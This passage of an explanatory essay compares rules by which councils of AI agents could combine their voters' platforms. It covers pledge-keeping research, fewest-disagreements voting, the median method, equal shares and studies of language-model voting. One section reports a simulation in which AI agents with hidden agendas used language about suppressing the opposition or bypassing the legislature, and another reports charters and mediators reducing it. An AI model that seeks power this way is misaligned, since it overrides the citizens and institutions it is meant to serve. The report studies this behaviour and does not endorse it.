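Human coalition governments also keep fewer promises than parties that govern alone. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Single-party governments had the highest fulfilment rates, even when they lacked a majority in the legislature. In countries where coalitions are the norm, such as Austria and Italy, governing parties typically fulfil only half of their pledges, according to The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?*

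Within a coalition, a party was most likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the chief executive's post or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. Sharing a pledge therefore seems to protect it in human coalitions, but agents voting issue by issue can break a pledge they all share. One likely reason for the difference is that coalition parties usually negotiate a programme for the whole term, so somebody checks that its parts fit together. But many shared pledges are probably simple ones, such as "build the tram", which a faithful majority of agents would also keep.

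Voters seem to accept a broken pledge more readily when features of the party or the coalition made it hard to fulfil. *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments* (Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments in Finland and Germany, where people judged hypothetical broken pledges. The effect held whatever people thought of the pledge itself. Agent B could reasonably cite the coalition as an excuse if A and C outvoted it on the tax, but this would be a poor excuse for breaking a pledge that all three had made.

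### The package with the fewest disagreements

A council can protect a shared commitment by writing it down as a condition and ruling out every package that violates it. It must then choose among the remaining packages. One option is to pick the one with the fewest total disagreements, counting one each time an agent's platform differs from the package on an issue.

Since the issue-by-issue majority has the most matches with the platforms, this rule picks it whenever it is permitted. The result changes only when the majority package is forbidden, as on the clinic council:

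| Package (clinic, tram, tax) | Disagreements with A (111) | With B (100) | With C (010) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (forbidden) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 011 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The rule guarantees a funded budget, but the three platforms tie, so the tie-break decides whose programme the town gets. Favouring the cheapest package or the longest-serving agent would effectively choose the winner in advance, so drawing lots is probably the fairest method.

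Larger councils may avoid the tie. If three agents stand on A's platform, two on B's and two on C's, then A's platform, 111, has 8 disagreements and the other two have 10 each. Any two of these platforms differ on exactly two issues, so the rule picks the platform with the most agents.

The rule protects only commitments that somebody has written down as conditions. Suppose a town has twelve possible projects and can afford only eight without a tax rise. Each of three agents supports eight projects and opposes a different four, and all three promise not to raise the tax. Building any eight projects without a tax rise produces 16 disagreements with the agents' platforms, one for each project built and two for each of the four left out. Building all twelve with a tax rise produces only 15, one for each project and three for the tax, so the rule would choose this option even though every agent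 had promised not to raise the tax. If the council made that promise a condition, it would build eight projects, but all 495 ways of choosing them would tie.

If the agents rank packages by how many positions match their platforms, this rule never gives a jointly worse outcome, because a package that every agent preferred would have fewer disagreements in total. It can give one if they rank packages in other ways. The council could guard against this by holding one more vote, in which it may replace its decision with any package that every agent prefers. In the tram example, all three agents would have voted to switch to the cheap supplier. Someone would still have to propose the better package, which Ali's language models often failed to do, but a computer could find it if the platforms were complete rankings.

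### Consistency, strategy and accuracy

The fewest-disagreements rule can also reward an agent for misstating its position. Suppose the tie-break favours A, so the clinic council adopts 111 and raises the tax. If B had stood on 000 instead of 100, the majority package would have been 010, which is permitted and leaves the tax alone. B would have got its way on the tax but lost the clinic, so misstating its position on the clinic helps only if its voters care more about the tax. If an agent is bound by its platform, whoever writes the platform would have to include the misstatement before the election.

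Dietrich and List prove that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. On yes-or-no issues, their theorem applies to any condition that majority votes can break, such as the clinic council's. No rule can then do all of the following:

- accept every combination of platforms that each satisfy the condition;
- always produce a package that satisfies it;
- treat all agents equally;
- treat any two packages evenly when the council splits between them;
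- prevent any agent from moving the result on an issue towards its own position by misstating its views.

Issue-by-issue majority voting does not guarantee a permitted package. The fewest-disagreements rule gives agents opportunities to misstate their views, and premise-based voting does the same on issues whose outcomes it derives from the others. A council could instead restrict the platforms, for example by accepting only agents that line up from left to right. Dietrich and List extend this idea to amounts. If one agent in every pair proposes figures at least as high as the other's on every item, the middle agent's whole package wins and is consistent. But such restrictions might prevent voters from electing the agents they want.

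Dietrich and List conclude that the median method, which takes the middle position on each issue separately, performs reasonably well overall, though imperfectly. It differs from fewest disagreements, which compares whole permitted packages. On yes-or-no issues, the median method is the same as majority voting, so it produces the forbidden 110 on the clinic council.

The main advantage of the median method is that no agent can improve the result on an issue by misstating its views. On the parks council, with platforms of 30, 50 and 90, the median is 50 and the average is about 57. If the council used the average, the agent at 30 could claim to want 0 and lower spending to about 47. Under the median method, the same claim would change nothing. This protection covers only agents acting alone, so two agents could still trade votes across issues.

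The median method also works well for questions with right answers. Dietrich and List assume that members judge independently and are equally reliable, and that each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. The chance that the median is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. The risk of an inconsistent result also falls toward zero, because the right answers are consistent.

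Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic. They also analyse groups in which shared evidence or other common influences sometimes mislead everyone. Larger groups of this kind are still more accurate, but accuracy levels off below certainty. Councils of agents built on the same model are probably like this.

None of this helps the clinic council much, because its agents agree on the facts and disagree only about what to build. For linked promises like these, the fewest-disagreements rule seems the better choice, provided the council publishes its conditions and tie-break before the election.

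### Giving each agent a share of the budget

Majority voting can also let a larger group take an entire budget. Suppose nine agents have 9 million to spend. Six want three road projects, the other three want a library, and each project costs 3 million. Many towns that let residents vote on part of the budget fund the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under this method, called utilitarian greedy, all 9 million would go to the roads.

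The method of equal shares instead gives each agent 1 million, which can go only to projects that the agent supports. The six road agents each pay 500,000 toward each of two roads, which uses up their shares. The other three pay 1 million each for the library. This gives the smaller group its part of the budget, but nobody's platform contained two roads and a library, and six of the nine agents would rather have had a third road than the library.

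The method can leave money unspent. Suppose the clinic council has 4 million, and the clinic and the tram each cost 4 million. Each agent's share is about 1.33 million. The clinic's two supporters, A and B, can raise only 2.67 million, and so can the tram's, A and C, so the town builds neither. The council needs another rule to spend the money, and the two projects tie again with two supporters each.

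*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested how different rules perform when AI agents predict their principals' votes badly. It used 363 simulated elections, which combined different models, ballot formats and counting rules with data from three American presidential elections and a 2023 budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, although the abstract of the version published in 2026 describes them as real-world elections.

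In Aarau, residents distributed 10 points among at least three of 33 projects, and the town chose the winners by the method of equal shares. Each of six language models then used the survey answers of 505 voters to fill in a ballot for every voter. When projects were compared in pairs, the agents' preferences matched the voters' an average of 5.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the two-candidate American elections.

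The collective results were much closer. In the budget votes, the winners under equal shares and another proportional method matched the winners from the human ballots with an average consistency of 69.9%. This was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy, or 22.8% higher when the researchers compared the same number of winners.

A rule that hides individual errors this well may also ignore individual votes. Majumdar and colleagues explain that under equal shares, cheap projects need little support, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the Aarau voters, 84% of the winning projects still won. This measure doesn't show how well a rule represents voters, since a rule that always funded the same projects would score 100%.

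The agents' choices also depended on the form of the ballot. People's choices were 97% consistent across formats such as approving projects and distributing points, compared with a reported 71% to 76% for four of the models. All the models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be more consistent. A council could avoid part of the problem by taking positions directly from written platforms.

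### When the model chooses the rule

A town might ask a language model to combine everyone's preferences fairly without specifying a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle such requests. In each case, two users had rated five options, and the model had to recommend one.

Du focused on cases where two common rules gave different answers. In one example, one user rated option C at 1 and the other rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. C has the highest combined rating, but D leaves the less satisfied user better off. When the users let the models decide how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

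Du ran 600 such cases with random ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the users delegated the choice of rule, the models always recommended an option, but differed in how often they picked the one with the highest combined rating:

| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81.0% | 86.0% |

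Nearly all the other choices favoured the less satisfied user. The models applied either rule correctly in all 1,500 trials where Du told them which one to use. But when Du repeated an identical request that left the rule open, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in about 20%.

When the users didn't say who should choose the rule, the models still made a recommendation in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which to use. They usually still made a recommendation when both users had the same favourite, so they weren't simply refusing to help.

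A council is far more complicated than two users rating five options in a single exchange, but these results are still a strong reason to write down the decision rule before the agents meet. Otherwise, replacing the model that combines the votes could change the town's decisions even if every platform stayed the same.

### Charters, mediators and bridging statements

A council can also try to improve how its agents deliberate. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, and they faced a budget crisis and a water shortage over ten sessions.

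Some runs had a constitutional charter that instructed the legislators and the prime minister to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Some also had an AI mediator that summarised the debate and drafted compromises. The researchers measured misconduct with a "power-preservation index", which scores language about actions such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature.

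| | Basic charter, free debate | Constitutional charter, free debate | Constitutional charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-preservation index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

These differences are large, but the researchers ran each version only a few times. The index also depends on fixed rules for tagging the agents' words. The charter put language about minorities and public welfare into the agents' instructions, so it may have changed how they talked more than how they governed. The published comparison doesn't include a mediator without the charter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mediation.

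The index doesn't measure how closely results follow the platforms either. In one debate, the mediator proposed a wealth tax with independent audits and an expiry date, which addressed progressive, conservative and libertarian concerns. The compromise may have been sensible, but the results don't show whether it fulfilled anyone's promises.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied a more limited use of mediation. Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the votes, speeches and other records of 138 Swiss lawmakers in six parties. The agents within each party helped write bridging statements on proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. These statements are meant to reflect the views of people who disagree.

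In each of five rounds, a mediator model drafted four statements, and the agents rated how well each one represented them, from 1 to 5. The mediator then used their comments on the best statement to write the next drafts. Gudiño-Rosero grouped lawmakers by voting record and counted a group as covered if its average rating was at least 3.75. The measure weights every group equally, so covering a large faction can't make up for leaving out a small one.

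By the end, the statements covered clearly more groups than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, 9 of 12 for the Greens, 9 of 10 each for the Centre and the Liberals, 7 of 11 for the Swiss People's Party, and 3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party.

The agents, not the lawmakers, gave these ratings, and some agents may have represented their lawmakers poorly. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. Press releases are also a weak standard because a party may write them to persuade voters or project unity.

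Gudiño-Rosero warns that a statement that includes every group can hide disagreements voters need to know about. Agents A, B and C could all endorse a statement calling for better public services and a balanced budget, and the town still wouldn't know whether to build the clinic. In the Swiss study, each agent's position stayed tied to its lawmaker's recorded vote. A bridging statement can help a council find or explain a compromise, but the council still needs a rule for adopting one.

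### What each rule prevents and costs

A council can combine these rules. For example, it could choose the package with the fewest disagreements and then allow changes that every agent supports.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue majority (the median method for yes-or-no issues) | An agent acting alone gaining on an issue by misstating its views | The result can break a condition that links three or more issues |
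| Fewest disagreements among permitted packages | Violations of any written condition | Ties can decide the result, agents can gain from misstating positions, and unwritten shared promises remain at risk |
| Premise-based voting | Contradictions between linked decisions | The choice of premises can decide the result, and the council may break a promise that every agent made |
| A compromise package that survives a final vote | A programme that most voters oppose as a whole | The council may have to give up almost half of the majority positions |
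| Unanimity | Decisions that leave any agent's principals worse off than the status quo, if agents judge their interests correctly | Agents can miss agreements that would help everyone |
| A final vote to make changes that every agent supports | Jointly worse outcomes, if somebody proposes the better option | Agents need fuller rankings than most platforms provide |
| Equal shares | A majority spending the whole budget on its own projects | New packages become more likely, popular expensive projects may lose, and money may remain unspent |
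| Letting a model choose the rule | Delay over which rule to use | The result can change with the model, or between runs of the same model |
| A charter and a mediator | Possibly some power-seeking and deadlock | Whoever writes the charter or runs the mediator gains influence, and the evidence is weak |
| Bridging statements | Official texts that leave out smaller factions | They can hide disagreements, and they don't settle the decision |
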